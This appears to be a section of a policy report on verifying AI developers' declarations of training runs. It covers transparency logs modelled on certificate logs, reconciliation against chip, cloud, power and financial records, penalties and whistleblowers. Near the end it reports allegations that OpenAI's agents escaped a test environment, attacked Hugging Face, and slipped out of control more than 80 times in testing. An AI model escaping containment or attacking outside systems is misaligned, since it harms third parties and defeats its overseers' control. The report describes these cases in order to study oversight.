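The best evidence that public logs expose what audits miss is the case of Symantec, which ran several large certificate authorities. On 14 September 2015, one of them, Thawte, issued a pre-certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google found it in the logs, and Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) announced the discovery four days later in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*. The pre-certificate had come from an internal test at Symantec.

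Symantec investigated and reported 23 unauthorized test certificates. Google then found several more "using only the Certificate Transparency logs and a few minutes of work" (Sleevi 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). A second Symantec audit found another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* dates the practice from April 2009, so it had continued for more than six years. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016.

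In January 2017, Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, searched the public logs and found about 270 suspicious certificates, many containing words such as "test". In its reply, *Issue T*, Symantec traced 127 of them to one of its partners. As Google kept asking questions, the number in doubt grew to at least 30,000, according to the notice quoted in ma.ttias.be's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*. Symantec disputed this, as Redmond Magazine reported in *Google To Distrust 30k HTTPS Certs in Chrome Issued by Symantec* (2017), but the browser makers agreed to stop trusting its certificates in stages. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) scheduled the last stage for October 2018. Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert.

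The logs did not contain everything Symantec had done wrong. In 2015, Chrome required logging only for extended validation certificates, and Sleevi thought wider logging might have exposed the problem sooner. The logs gave outsiders a few definite cases, and questions about those cases led to the discovery of the rest. Outsiders could also recognize a bad entry, since Google knew which certificates it had requested for google.com. Even then, browser makers took more than a year to remove an authority on which so many websites depended.

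### What a log of training runs would contain

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data, if there is a rule for what to admit. For training, the developer would make the first entry before the run starts, giving its identity, the planned compute, and hashes of the code, settings and data. It would add hashes of the weights at intervals during the run, and a hash of the final weights in the last entry. The log's signed receipt would accompany the model as a timestamp accompanies a certificate.

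Anyone who trained the model further would need a new entry naming the old weights as the starting point. Without that entry, the new weights would have no receipt, and a host that checked them would refuse the model. The log could easily hold millions of entries for small adaptations of existing models, but Laurie warns that a log too large for anyone to watch might as well not exist, so it would probably need a compute threshold for entries.

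Requiring an entry in advance matters because a developer can't backdate one. Suppose a company trains a model in secret and decides a year later to sell it. It could submit the weights that day, but the log would have no entries from before or during the run. The company would have to invent a new run, wait as long as that run would have taken, and supply records that passed inspection.

Inspection of the log entries would have to be thorough, because a training entry is easier to falsify than a certificate entry. A browser can compare a logged certificate with the one it receives, but a logged training run is only a description. Re-execution or hardware attestation would have to show that the run produced the model's weights. Without such a check, developers could log secretly trained models with false histories.

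It is also unclear who would monitor the log. A bank can recognize a certificate it never requested, but no outsider knows a developer's training runs that well. Outsiders could look for released models with no log entry, missing intermediate weights, or a model far more capable than its declared compute suggests, but these signs are weaker than the evidence Google had in 2015.

Certificate logs offer a workable answer to who should run a training log. The 2015 pre-certificate for google.com appeared in logs run by Google and DigiCert, both companies with their own stake in the system. Regulators in different countries, or a regulator and a nonprofit, could run the logs for training. Under a treaty, two rival states could each run a log, and a model would need receipts from both, so neither state could approve a secret entry alone.

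Developers would object to publishing the dates and sizes of their runs, which would reveal their plans to competitors. Website owners raised a similar objection about domain names, and Chrome refused to let them hide any. Chromium's *Certificate Transparency* argues that hiding names would also let attackers and untrustworthy authorities hide certificates. A training log could publish only hashes and let the verifier see the underlying records. This would protect commercial secrets, but the public could do little more than count entries, and the verifier would have to do most of the monitoring.

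### Who could refuse an unlogged model

In security engineering, a relying party is whoever decides whether to accept something, as a browser accepts a certificate. The browser is an unusually good one. A few companies make nearly all browsers, the check is automatic, and the user doesn't have to decide anything. AI models have no single equivalent, but several kinds of organization could do part of the job:

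| Relying party | What it could check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | The hash of the weights loaded on its machines | Models on a developer's own machines |
| App store | A receipt from the app's publisher | A substituted model, if the app reaches it over the internet |
| Large customer | A receipt, required by contract | A substituted model, unless the customer can verify which weights are answering |
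| Regulator | A receipt, as a condition of sale | Models that the developer never sells |

Cloud hosts are in the strongest position because they can check the weights as well as the paperwork. But some of the largest developers, including Google, run their own clouds, so they would be checking themselves. Customers and app stores would need hardware attestation. The machines that serve a model could attest to the hash of its weights, which the customer's software would then look up in the log. This would let users know which model they are dealing with, a need that Aguirre and Millet identified.

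Partial enforcement would also work less well for models than for certificates. Laurie argues that even if only some browsers check the logs, the rest gain a kind of herd immunity. An attacker who used an unlogged certificate widely would eventually meet a browser that checked. But a developer can choose its customers, so if a tenth of buyers ask for no receipt, it can sell the unlogged model to them. A refusal scheme for AI would therefore need either a law or agreement among nearly all the large buyers and hosts.

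These organizations would also lose something by refusing an unlogged model. A browser maker loses little by rejecting one bad certificate, since the site can get another within hours. But a customer may have built its products around the model, and a host may lose one of its largest clients. Browsers took a year to stop trusting Symantec's certificates, which suggests that relying parties would be slow to act against a major developer, even with good evidence.

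### Existing logs for AI

Several research systems already apply parts of this design to AI. The closest is *Atlas* (2025), a framework for tracing how a model was made. Software on the training machines records changes to the weights and settings, and verifiers can access the resulting statements through an append-only Merkle tree. *Atlas* can also link the tree for one stage of a model's life to the tree for the next, which would suit a model that several companies train in turn. It is designed for users who want to know where a model came from. It would not record a run on machines without its software.

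*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that combines detailed training logs into a Merkle tree and publishes only the root, on a blockchain. The developer keeps the logs private and can later prove that it has not altered them. *Right to History* (2026) uses a similar tree for the actions of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer. It does not cover training.

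Public logs of model signatures exist too. Sigstore, a free service for signing software, keeps a public append-only log, and an associated project called Model Transparency lets developers sign model files and record the signatures there. An entry shows who signed a finished set of files and when, but not how the developer trained the model. Signing is also voluntary.

None of these is a public register of large training runs, and none has relying parties that reject unregistered models. The EU, California and New York laws described earlier don't create such a register either. The cryptography is mature, and browsers have used it on a vast scale. The missing part is an organized group of hosts and buyers prepared to refuse unregistered models.

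### Models that never leave the company

The main objection is that a certificate is useless unless someone shows it to a browser, while a model can be valuable without ever leaving the company that trained it. Its developer can use it to write software, analyze data or do AI research without any relying party seeing it. Certificate Transparency doesn't try to cover the equivalent case, which is certificates that an organization issues for its own internal sites, and Chromium explains that public logs won't accept them. This gap is harmless because those certificates work only on devices that the organization has set up to trust them. But keeping a dangerous model internal doesn't make it safer, and its use in AI research may be exactly what a treaty is meant to limit.

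A simple comparison shows how far the objection goes. Let I be the value of a model's internal use, E its value to outside customers, C the cost of training it, and B the burden of logging it, including any duties the entry brings. Leaving penalties aside, the developer gains:

- with logging: I + E − B − C
- without logging: I − C

The difference is E − B. If the developer means to sell the model, it gains by logging whenever sales are worth more than the burden, however useful the model is internally. If it means to keep the model, E is zero, and any burden makes it better off not logging. If the rule forbids the run, logging is not an option, and the developer gains from an unlogged run whenever I is greater than C.

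The best reply starts from the size of C. Training the largest models is so expensive that most developers need outside revenue to pay for it. Because runs must be logged in advance, a company that trains in secret gives up the right to sell that model later, unless it can pass off a false history. This restriction covers direct sales, access over the internet, licensing, and any plan to use a model internally first and release it afterward. It also covers some purely internal use, because many developers rent their machines, and a cloud host could refuse to run unlogged weights even when the only users were the developer's own staff. To do this without seeing the weights, the host would need the machines to report a trustworthy hash.

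The reply does not apply to a developer that owns its data centers and can pay for a model from other income, or to a government that wants a model for military or intelligence work. It is also weak for models whose weights anyone can download, since people can run them on their own machines.

A developer can also profit indirectly from a hidden model. If the model helps staff design a better product, the developer can train and log that product honestly, and every relying party will accept it. Supporters could require each log entry to name the models that contributed to the run, including those that generated its data. The verifier would then have to establish that this list was complete.

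## The case for checking declarations against records kept by others

Even a model kept entirely in-house takes chips, electricity and money to train, and most of these come from other companies. Chip makers record what they shipped, cloud companies what they billed, utilities what they metered and lenders what they financed. They keep these records mainly to get paid, and usually create them long before anyone questions a declaration. Supporters of this approach want the verifier to work out a developer's computing capacity from these records and check the declaration against it.

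The argument rests on incentives. A cloud company that leaves hours off an invoice loses revenue, and the customer cannot edit the company's copy. Several records also cover the same machines. Let p₁ be the chance that one kind of record exposes an omission, p₂ the chance for another, and so on. If the records were independent, the chance that all of them missed it would be:

P(miss) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

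If four kinds of records each had an independent 50% chance of revealing an omission, checking all four would miss only about 6% of omissions. In practice, one cause can defeat several of these checks at once. For example, if the chips belong to an affiliate the verifier does not know about, the verifier will not request any of the affiliate's records, so checking four kinds is no better than checking one.

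### Chip sales and registries

Sales records are the most direct evidence of how many chips a developer has. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have authorities collect several years of these records from chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei, from distributors, and from server builders such as Dell and Supermicro. The authorities would use them to check whether mandatory reporting had missed any relevant hardware.

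Following a chip after its first sale is harder. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, write that some buyers purchase directly from Nvidia, while others go through server builders or a scattered network of small resellers. They conclude that tracing every chip through its paperwork would not be feasible, and they rate the effectiveness of checking export documents as "low". However, they are concerned with buyers who disguise their identity. A well-known developer that orders tens of thousands of chips in its own name leaves a much shorter paper trail.

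A registry like the directory of chip owners that Shavit proposed would turn separate sales into a running ledger. Under a scheme in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), owners would register their chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator, and every sale would update the entry. The paper estimates that this could be ready in less than a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would also have customs officers compare shipments with the ledger. For each developer, the ledger should then satisfy:

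chips held = opening stock + deliveries − sales − retirements

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares a chip registry to nuclear material accountancy, in which inspectors track declared material from one facility to the next. If the number of chips on site differs from the number in the registry, someone has made a mistake or lied. Even when the numbers match, inspectors learn only how many chips the developer could use, not what it used them for.

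The United States has only parts of such a ledger. Avellar and Grunewald report that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that enforces US export controls, can see the quantities and buyers in export filings, which are not public. The filings add up past shipments but do not show what a site holds now. Only foreign data centers with a special pre-approved status have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The filings also do not cover sales from American suppliers to American data centers, because those are not exports. This is a serious gap, since American companies train many of the largest models.

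### Cloud invoices

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules. The companies would secure their infrastructure, keep records of large customers' use, verify what those customers reported, and cut off customers who broke the rules. If a developer reported training several small models, each below the threshold, the cloud company would compare that report with the hardware the developer had used and flag any mismatch for investigation.

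Heim and colleagues assessed how easily a customer could falsify each kind of record that cloud companies hold. Customers can fake many of the details that identify them. They can also change a job's power use or network traffic, though probably with some loss of performance. But billing data, such as the type of hardware and the number of hours, would be very difficult or impossible for them to alter. Cloud companies generally cannot inspect a customer's code and data. So the most reliable records show how much hardware a customer had and for how long, but not what the customer ran on it.

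Billing data can sometimes rule out a large run because, as Heim and colleagues point out, a customer's total compute is an upper limit on any single job. Suppose a developer with no other hardware paid for 2.5 million H100-hours in a year. Even at the peak speed the European Commission uses in its example, those hours amount to 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the developer cannot have trained a model with 10^25 FLOP that year. For a customer that paid for 50 million hours, the limit is too high to rule out such a run.

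The "compute provisioning audits" that Avellar and Grunewald propose would make this a routine check. They have in mind a rule that limits how much compute a foreign cloud company may sell to certain customers if it wants to buy US chips. The audit has four steps:

1. The cloud company collects its allocation logs and its billing or usage records, and links them to each customer.
2. It calculates the customer's FLOP from the hardware, with the same formula as the European Commission. If it cannot measure utilization, it assumes a standard value or estimates one from power use.
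3. It adds up the customer's jobs and compares them with the total chip-hours it billed.
4. It reports each customer's total to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year.

The comparison with the bill tests whether the list of jobs is complete. If the listed jobs used 40 million H100-hours and the customer paid for 46 million, 6 million hours are unaccounted for. At 40% utilization, those hours could hold a run of about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. They could also be idle time, because customers often pay for reserved chips whether or not they use them. Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits "medium", meaning that the audits give meaningful assurance but a sophisticated customer could evade them. For instance, a customer could divide its work among several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

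Both sets of figures come from the cloud company, which could use unbilled hours for its own purposes. To catch this, an auditor would have to compare total billing with what the machines could deliver. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for ten servers in Shanghai. Using their own unit of computing capacity, the researchers calculated that the servers could deliver at most 42,840 unit-hours in a 30-day month. The operator had billed 33,000, which was physically possible but left 23% of the capacity unaccounted for.

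Regulators currently have limited access to cloud records. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, would have made US cloud companies identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. According to Avellar and Grunewald, US export rules still did not directly regulate cloud access to chips in July 2026, although BIS could attach conditions on such access to an export license. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS explicit authority to regulate it. In a domestic investigation, the government can subpoena basic customer and payment records under the federal Stored Communications Act, but it generally needs a court order for more detailed records of use.

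### Electricity contracts and bills

A contract with a utility caps the power a site can draw, and the bills show how much energy it used. The contract is good evidence against a very large undeclared expansion, since a building with a 50-megawatt connection cannot run 100 megawatts of chips from the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests requiring registration of any data center that uses more than 1 megawatt, roughly enough to run 1,000 H100s.

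Electricity bills are less useful for counting chips. Suppose each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts when fully busy. An average load of 112 megawatts could then come from 80,000 fully busy chips or from 100,000 chips each drawing 80% as much. The verifier would need a physical count or data on how busy the chips were to tell which. Bills are also harder to interpret when several tenants share a building or when the site generates some of its own power. In the second case, the verifier would also need records of fuel purchases.

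Access to energy records varies by place. Heim and colleagues note that an EU directive requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use and installed power. Operators write these reports themselves, but a regulator could compare them with the utility's meter readings. US utilities generally treat a customer's bills as confidential, so a verifier would normally need the developer's consent or a legal order.

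### Spending, leases and depreciation

Anyone who leaves chips out of an inventory still has to explain the money that paid for them. A company's accounts record equipment purchases as capital spending and spread the cost over several years as depreciation. Under US accounting rules, most leases longer than a year also appear on the balance sheet. Cloud contracts may not, because a customer that does not control particular machines is usually buying a service rather than leasing equipment. Spending on these contracts then appears under operating costs or future purchase commitments, often combined with spending on storage and other services.

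Financial auditors check accounts for both correctness and completeness. With assets, they usually worry that a company has claimed too much, so they test whether the assets exist. They also look for debts the company has left out, for example by checking whether payments made after the end of the year were for bills that belonged in it. A verifier could look for undeclared chips in the same way, by examining payments to chip makers, cloud companies and landlords to find out what each payment was for.

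A company's published financial totals are too coarse to reveal undeclared chips. Suppose a company left 20,000 chips out of its declaration, and they cost $40,000 each, including servers and networking, for a total of $800 million. Auditors often treat an error as significant if it exceeds about 5% of pre-tax profit, which would be $2.5 billion for a company earning $50 billion. The chips cost less than a third of that. Depreciation over five years would come to $160 million a year, mixed in with the figures for ordinary servers. After that, the chips might have no value in the accounts but still be able to train models.

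The detailed list behind the accounts, called the fixed-asset register, is much more useful because it records individual purchases. The company and its auditor can see it, but shareholders can't. Companies listed on US exchanges publish quarterly and annual reports, whereas most private American companies publish no accounts. Lenders to private companies may know more, since a bank that accepts chips as security for a loan will want a list of them. The bank's main worry is that some of the listed chips don't exist, but the list still gives the verifier a minimum, because a developer that has pledged 100,000 chips to a bank can't credibly declare only 80,000 to a regulator.

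### China's capacity reports

China already combines several of these checks nationally. According to Li and colleagues, who work for a company developing its own system for measuring compute, operators report their capacity every quarter. Inspectors visit at least a tenth of machine rooms, chosen at random, and provincial authorities check electricity and network-traffic meters. If inspectors drew a new tenth every quarter, a room with a false report would have a 57% chance of a visit within two years.

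The system covers quite small sites. In January 2025, Shanghai's economy and information commission (上海市经济信息化委, 2025) told operators to enter every computing center above 100 standard racks, or a quarter of a megawatt at 2.5 kilowatts per rack, in a national register. A cluster of 4,000 H100s, which could reach the EU's threshold in about two months, would need at least 4 megawatts. *China Electronics News* (中国电子报, 2026) reported that the industry ministry also plans to inspect the energy use of companies with computing facilities across the country in 2026 and 2027. In Shanghai, the commission's notice for 2026 (上海市经济信息化委) covers facilities above 800 racks, or about 2 megawatts.

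China's national and provincial computing totals can appear within weeks. On 21 April 2026, a vice minister announced that the country's AI computing capacity had reached 1,882 EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second) at the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). Six days later, Zhejiang province's electricity company said that computing centers there had used 1.529 billion kilowatt-hours in the first quarter, an average load of about 710 megawatts, according to SMM's *Zhejiang's Q1 2026 Computing Center Electricity Consumption Surges 26.43% YoY* (2026). The utility evidently tracks computing centers separately from other customers, which would be very useful to a verifier elsewhere.

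China's example shows that a government can collect and check capacity reports from a large industry, but it is much weaker evidence that such a system could expose an undeclared training run. Li and colleagues point out that the reports describe how much computing capacity a region has, which can differ greatly from how much it uses. They cite a study of 155,410 chips at Alibaba in which only 68% were allocated to jobs until new scheduling software raised the figure to 93%. The reported capacity would have been the same before and after. The reports also use the chips' theoretical peak speed. When Li and colleagues rated four types of chip from datasheets and from measurements, the results differed by 10% to 74%. China uses the system for planning and saving energy, and a developer hiding a run from a treaty inspector would have a stronger reason to under-report than most operators have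 today.

### A hypothetical reconciliation

Suppose a developer declares that it owned 80,000 H100s during a 90-day period and rented none. Suppliers' records show 100,000 delivered to the company and its subsidiaries in the previous three years. Cloud invoices show another 21.6 million H100-hours, equivalent to 10,000 chips running throughout the period. The declaration is therefore 30,000 chips short. At 40% utilization, those chips could perform about 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, about nine times the EU's threshold.

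The verifier asks the developer to explain the difference of 20,000 between deliveries and declared chips, and then checks each answer with someone else:

| Developer's explanation | Chips confirmed | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Spares and failed chips | 2,000 | Serial numbers in storage and the maker's records of returns |
| Delays in installation | 7,000 | A site visit and the date the utility connected the building |
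| Resale before the period began | 4,000 | The buyer's records and the payment in both companies' accounts |
| Held by a subsidiary | 5,000 | The group's accounts and a count at the subsidiary's site |
| No explanation | 2,000 | |

The verifier should not believe that most of the missing 20,000 chips had broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a fleet of 1,056 chips whose operator replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would need about 450 replacements a year.

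An omission can also have an innocent explanation and still leave the declaration incomplete. If the rule covers only usable chips, the developer was right to leave out the spares, the uninstalled chips and the chips sold earlier, because it could not have trained anything on them during the period. But it could have trained on the subsidiary's 5,000 chips and the 10,000 rented ones. Even if it left those out by mistake, its capacity was 95,000 chips, and it now has to account for 205 million chip-hours instead of 173 million.

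The last 2,000 chips could perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days and would pass 10^25 after about five months. The verifier might accept this for one quarter but should not accept it for longer. It should also check again on the 7,000 uninstalled chips, because they can train models as soon as the building has power.

### Where outside records fall short

The corrected total gives compute accounting the independent capacity figure it needs, but the verifier still has to find out what 95,000 chips were doing. An inventory could rule out the prohibited run by itself only if it were too small to carry one out. For the largest developers, outside records can therefore support compute accounting but not replace it.

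Many of the records also arrive late. A provisioning report submitted twice a year could cover work that finished more than six months earlier, and audited accounts take even longer. At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s need only about 29 days to perform 10^25 FLOP. Delivery records are more timely, since chips have to arrive before anyone can train on them. A verifier that wants to prevent a run, rather than punish it afterward, should rely mainly on delivery records.

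Some developers have few outside suppliers. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own cloud, so it holds many of the records that independent companies would hold for another developer. Heim and colleagues would treat a company's internal use like that of any other customer, which would at least produce the records, but they would not be independent. The verifier would have to get independent records from further up the supply chain, from the factories that make the chips and the companies that assemble the servers.

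A supplier may also help a developer conceal undeclared training. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Supermicro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China and staging equipment for an inspection. If the charges are true, people at a company whose sales records the draft treaty would use were deceiving the inspectors. Comparing records from both sides of a sale makes such deception harder, because the chip maker knows how many chips the server builder received. But a large supplier may earn billions from one developer, and some cloud companies own shares in the developers they serve, so the verifier cannot assume that these companies have no interest in the result.

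The most immediate obstacle is legal. In April 2026, Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' own compute figures and that none had an independent technical way to verify that developers had disclosed all relevant runs. The EU's rules for general-purpose models let the Commission request information from the developer but give it no similar power over the developer's chip suppliers, utility or bank. California's attorney general can issue subpoenas in an investigation, but SB 53 does not require a list of runs, so leaving one out would not by itself justify an investigation. Reconciling the records as described above would require a law or treaty that let one verifier routinely obtain all of them, including those of subsidiaries and foreign cloud companies.

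## The case for penalties and whistleblowers

Giving one verifier routine access to all those records would require a far-reaching law, and supporters of penalties doubt that it is necessary. Tax and competition authorities try to deter cheating without proving that every taxpayer has declared every dollar or that there are no cartels. On this view, a regulator does not need proof that declarations are complete, as long as developers expect to lose more than they gain by hiding a run.

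### The deterrence condition

The economist Gary Becker gave this reasoning its standard form in 1968. For a developer that cares only about money, hiding a run is a bad bet if:

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the regulator catches the omission, F is the penalty, and G is what the developer gains by hiding the run instead of declaring it. G might be the cost of the safety tests the developer skips or the value of the months it saves by not waiting for approval.

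Suppose a developer gains $50 million from a hidden run. If the penalty is $1 million, the developer still comes out $49 million ahead when it is certain to be caught, so no amount of inspection would make the fine a deterrent. If the penalty is $900 million, any chance of detection above about 5.6% is enough to deter it. A regulator would therefore need to catch only one hidden run in 17, whereas Shavit's inspections were meant to catch nine in ten.

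Real penalties are less certain than this. The regulator has to prove the violation, and the fine may be well below the maximum. If the regulator proves its case half the time and the average fine is a third of $900 million, the chance of detection has to exceed 33%.

The regulator can improve the odds by taking away the gain as well. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete models it had trained on users' pictures. If deletion wipes out the whole gain, the condition becomes:

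p × (F + G) > G

If the fine is $1 million and a hidden run earns the developer $50 million, the regulator would still have to catch 98% of hidden runs to deter them. Deleting the model also comes too late if the developer has already used it to design its next product.

### Penalties in law in December 2026

California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The text that AGORA reproduces penalizes four things: failing to publish or send a required document, making a materially false statement, failing to report a serious incident, and breaking the company's own safety framework. Hiding a training run is not on the list, though a developer that hid one might still break the law indirectly, for instance by ignoring what its framework requires for models used inside the company. The text has no rule for counting violations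 when a company leaves the same model out of several documents, but a $50 million total would require at least 50 violations. The penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a well-funded start-up with few sales faces none.

From January 2027, New York's attorney general will be able to seek similar penalties under the RAISE Act, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Like SB 53, the act bans materially false statements about a developer's safety framework but excuses reasonable ones made in good faith, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Legislators in both states reduced the penalties before the laws took effect. New York had first set them at $10 million and $30 million, and California cut its penalty from $10 million to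 $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

New York will also require large developers to file disclosure statements with the state every two years, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's Department of Financial Services may consider further reporting requirements, which could include a list of training runs. However, the AI Law Wiki gives the penalty for not filing as $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

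The EU's fines are much larger. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

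Article 101 also covers "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", so if the Commission asks a developer which models it has trained above the threshold, leaving one out is a violation in itself. However, it is doubtful whether the Commission could demand a list of research models that the Act does not cover.

Because the maximum depends on turnover, the same hidden run is a much worse bet for some companies than for others. The table assumes a gain of $50 million and a fine at the maximum:

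| Annual turnover | Largest EU fine | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | €15 million | No chance is high enough |
| $1 billion | $30 million | No chance is high enough |
| $5 billion | $150 million | 33% |
| $30 billion | $900 million | 5.6% |

The EU's chance of detecting a hidden run is unknown. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

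### Cases so far

The known disputes under SB 53 concern models that OpenAI released, not undeclared runs. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused the company of breaking its own safety commitments, and possibly the law, when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. In September, the watchdog Midas Project said OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on losing control of its models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Both are allegations by private groups, which could make them because the models were public.

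A more serious case began in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. State officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). California sued OpenAI in November under unfair competition and public nuisance law.

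The suit shows how hard it can be to get a full list from a company, though it is not about undeclared training. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI refused to detail "the full universe of incidents known to the company". According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state has no independent list to check that number against. It had also issued subpoenas, and says it mostly received public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, a large company judged that resisting an investigation would be better for it than answering in full, and penalties are supposed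 to change that judgment.

### Personal liability and lost markets

Executives cannot treat prison as a cost of business, the way a company may treat a fine. Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required chief executives and finance chiefs of US-listed companies to certify their companies' financial reports. Anyone who willfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. A similar law for AI could require a named executive to certify that the company's list of training runs is complete. The company would still get most of the gain from a hidden run, but the signer would bear much of the risk. The signer would also have a reason to question staff before signing, which would make a hidden run harder to keep secret within the company. SB 53 and Article 101 contain no such rule and penalize only the developer.

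Losing access to a market can cost a developer more than any fine. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU regardless of where the developer is headquartered. A developer with $30 billion in annual turnover, a quarter of it from the EU, would lose $3.75 billion if it couldn't sell there for six months, more than four times the largest fine. But a ban on the hidden model alone would cost the developer nothing if it never meant to sell that model. To deter internal use, a regulator would need the power to block the developer's other models, and customers who depended on those would object. The slow removal of Symantec's certificates suggests that such a threat would not be fully credible.

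### What insiders add

A regulator with a small staff can still have a good chance of detection if a developer's own employees might talk. Training a large model takes people to prepare data, write code, keep the machines running and pay the bills. Let k be the number who know about a hidden run, and q the chance that any one of them reports it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is:

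P(report) = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If 50 people know about an undeclared training run and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. A $79 million penalty would then outweigh a $50 million gain in expectation, and the regulator would not need any sensors in the data center.

However, a developer can reduce both numbers. Most of the 50 might know about the run without knowing that the company left it out of its declaration. If only eight people knew both facts, the chance would fall to 15%. If the company instead chose 50 especially loyal people, each with a 0.2% chance of reporting, the chance would be about 10%. AI may also reduce the number of possible witnesses by replacing engineers on the team. California's complaint describes developers as racing to have AI models build the next generation of models.

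Colleagues also influence one another. Suppose that in four companies out of five nobody would report, while in the fifth each employee has a 10% chance of doing so. The average chance per employee is still 2%, but the chance that someone reports a run known to 50 people is now about 20%. Involving more people hardly raises that chance, because someone at the fifth company is already almost certain to report, and nobody at the other four would report however many people knew.

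The formula can fail badly, as it did for the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program, which employed tens of thousands of people in violation of a treaty that took effect in 1975. Even for only 10,000 employees, each with one chance in 1,000 of speaking out, the formula predicts that a report is almost certain. Western governments had suspicions, but the first senior insider to describe the program to them, Vladimir Pasechnik, did not defect until 1989.

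Secrets become harder to keep over time, at least in companies that people can leave. If each of 50 people has a 2% chance of reporting a secret run each year, the chance that at least one of them reports it within three years is 95%. This helps to deter a developer that expects to be in business for years, but a report in the third year comes too late to stop a run that takes two months.

### Whistleblower programs and interviews

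Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programs and staff interviews as two of six largely independent ways to verify an international agreement. They think a whistleblower program could encourage and reward reports of treaty violations while protecting commercial secrets by keeping the reports narrow and non-public. It would need no new technology, so states could start quickly. It could also cover all four of their conditions, including the absence of undeclared clusters, because an employee may know about a building missing from every inventory.

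Baker and colleagues think a full whistleblower program could verify compliance by itself, but they call its effectiveness "unclear" because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. They also consider ways to protect whistleblowers in countries where the state might punish them for helping a foreign verifier.

Interviews reach people who would never volunteer information. An employee can avoid reporting a run by doing nothing, but when an interviewer asks directly, the employee has to admit it or lie. Suppose 50 of a company's 2,000 technical staff know about a hidden run. If the verifier interviews 100 staff at random, it has about a 92% chance of questioning at least one of the 50. But if each of them has only a 10% chance of revealing the secret when questioned, the chance of exposing the run falls to about 22%. Interviewers can improve on this by asking several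 people separately about the same weeks of work and comparing their answers. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might also help, though they warn that governments could abuse it.

### Whistleblower protections in force

SB 53 bars developers from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a violation or a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. If the employee shows in court that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

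SB 53's definition of a covered employee includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who schedules jobs on a cluster may be the best witness to a hidden run but would often not be covered. Contractors are also excluded, because legislators removed them from an earlier version of the bill. Employees outside the definition can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal acts. But because SB 53 does not require a developer to declare its runs, an employee who reported an undeclared one might not be reporting anything illegal.

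The EU's AI Office has opened a secure, confidential channel for people who work with AI providers, as the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai reported (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The AI Act also extends the EU's general ban on retaliation against whistleblowers to people who report violations of the Act. The July attack showed why the EU needs inside sources. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post.

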